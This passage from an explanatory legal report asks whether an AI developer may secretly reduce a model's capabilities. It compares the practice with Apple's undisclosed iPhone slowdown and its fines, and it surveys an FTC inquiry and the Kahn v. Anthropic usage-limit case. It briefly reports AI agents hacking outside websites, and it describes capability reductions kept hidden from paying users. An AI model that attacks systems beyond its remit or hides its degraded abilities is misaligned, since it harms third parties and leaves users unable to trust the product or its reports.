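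Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. If a developer relies on a built-in reduction to keep a model safe, an auditor would have good reason to check whether light fine-tuning reverses it, but an auditor concerned only with safety would have much less reason to check whether the reduction also made the model worse at ordinary programming.

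### Apple's slowed iPhones

The best-known precedent for secretly reduced performance is Apple's slowing of iPhones. In January 2017, Apple released an update, iOS 10.2.1, to stop some older iPhones from shutting down unexpectedly. It slowed the phones when their batteries could no longer supply enough power at peak demand. Apple extended the feature to the iPhone 7 that December with iOS 11.2, but didn't clearly tell owners that either update could slow their phones.

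Users worked it out that same month. One reported on Reddit that his iPhone had become much faster after he replaced the battery. John Poole, whose company makes the speed test Geekbench, then plotted the scores of many phones and found clusters of unusually slow phones running the newer software. Apple confirmed the practice within days, apologised, and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29. It later let owners see their battery's condition and turn the slowdown off.

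In February 2020, France's consumer protection agency, the DGCCRF, announced that Apple had agreed to pay a €25 million fine for a misleading commercial practice by omission. The agency objected that Apple hadn't told iPhone owners that software updates could slow their phones. It also noted that owners couldn't go back to the earlier version, and that many had therefore bought a new battery or phone. French law on misleading omissions implements the same EU directive that would apply to an AI subscription.

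In the United States, Apple agreed that year to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a class action, without admitting wrongdoing. It paid another $113 million to settle claims by a group of state attorneys general, who accused it of concealing the slowdown. Neither settlement produced a court ruling that hidden slowing is illegal, so they are a better guide to what regulators object to than to how a judge would rule.

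Anthropic planned in June to reduce performance without notifying users, as Apple had done. In both cases, users had an innocent explanation for what they saw, because phones slow down with age and AI models make mistakes. People also relied on the product when deciding how to spend their money. An iPhone owner might replace a phone that only needed a new battery, and an engineer might abandon a good idea because Fable 5 had implemented it badly. France fined Apple even though its motive was reasonable, so an AI developer probably couldn't excuse concealment just by citing safety.

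The comparison with Apple is much weaker for a built-in reduction, because Apple changed phones that people already owned, while Fable 5.2 had its reduction from the first day of sale. Its buyers never had a faster version to lose, and they can still use Opus 5.5. Even the June limit was there when Fable 5 launched. The closest AI equivalent to Apple's update would be secretly weakening a model that customers were already paying for.

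iPhone owners also had a much better test. They could put in a new battery and see the same phone speed up, whereas users of Fable 5.2 can't restore the missing skill and compare.

### Complaints and inquiries since June

As of early December 2026, there is no known lawsuit, regulator's decision or detailed legal analysis about either the hidden limit on Fable 5 or the reduction in Fable 5.2. The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The Associated Press' report on the investigation, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), mentions AI agents that had hacked outside websites, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also connects the later demands for information to safety. The investigation covers possible unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of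 OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), so it could in theory extend to hidden limits, but nothing public suggests that it has.

The most relevant court case concerns usage limits rather than capability reductions. Five days after Fable 5's launch, a subscriber named Karl Kahn sued Anthropic over its Claude Max plans. The complaint, *Kahn v. Anthropic, PBC* (2026), alleges that the company promised "5x or 20x more usage" than its cheaper Pro plan but delivered much less over a week. Anthropic replied that the multiples applied to each five-hour session and pointed to an explanation on its website.

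On 6 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse let part of the case proceed. In the *Order on Motion to Dismiss*, he found it plausible that reasonable customers who pay by the month would expect the extra usage by the month. He remarked that the explanation was "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*). At this early stage, the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims were true, but his ruling suggests that a detail in a system card may not correct a misleading impression on a sales page.

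The order also shows an obstacle to similar cases about capabilities. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under California's main consumer statute, but let him try again, because Kahn hadn't given enough detail to show that he used Claude for personal purposes. Many people who write AI kernels would also have difficulty showing this.

The other obstacle is getting evidence. Kahn could calculate the shortfall because Anthropic had emailed subscribers estimates of their weekly usage. It told most Pro users to expect 40 to 80 hours with one model and most users of the $200 plan to expect 240 to 480, which is six times as much rather than 20. Each subscriber received only the email for their own plan, so the calculation required combining several emails. Anthropic hasn't sent anyone equivalent figures for Fable 5.2's skill at kernel work with and without the reduction.
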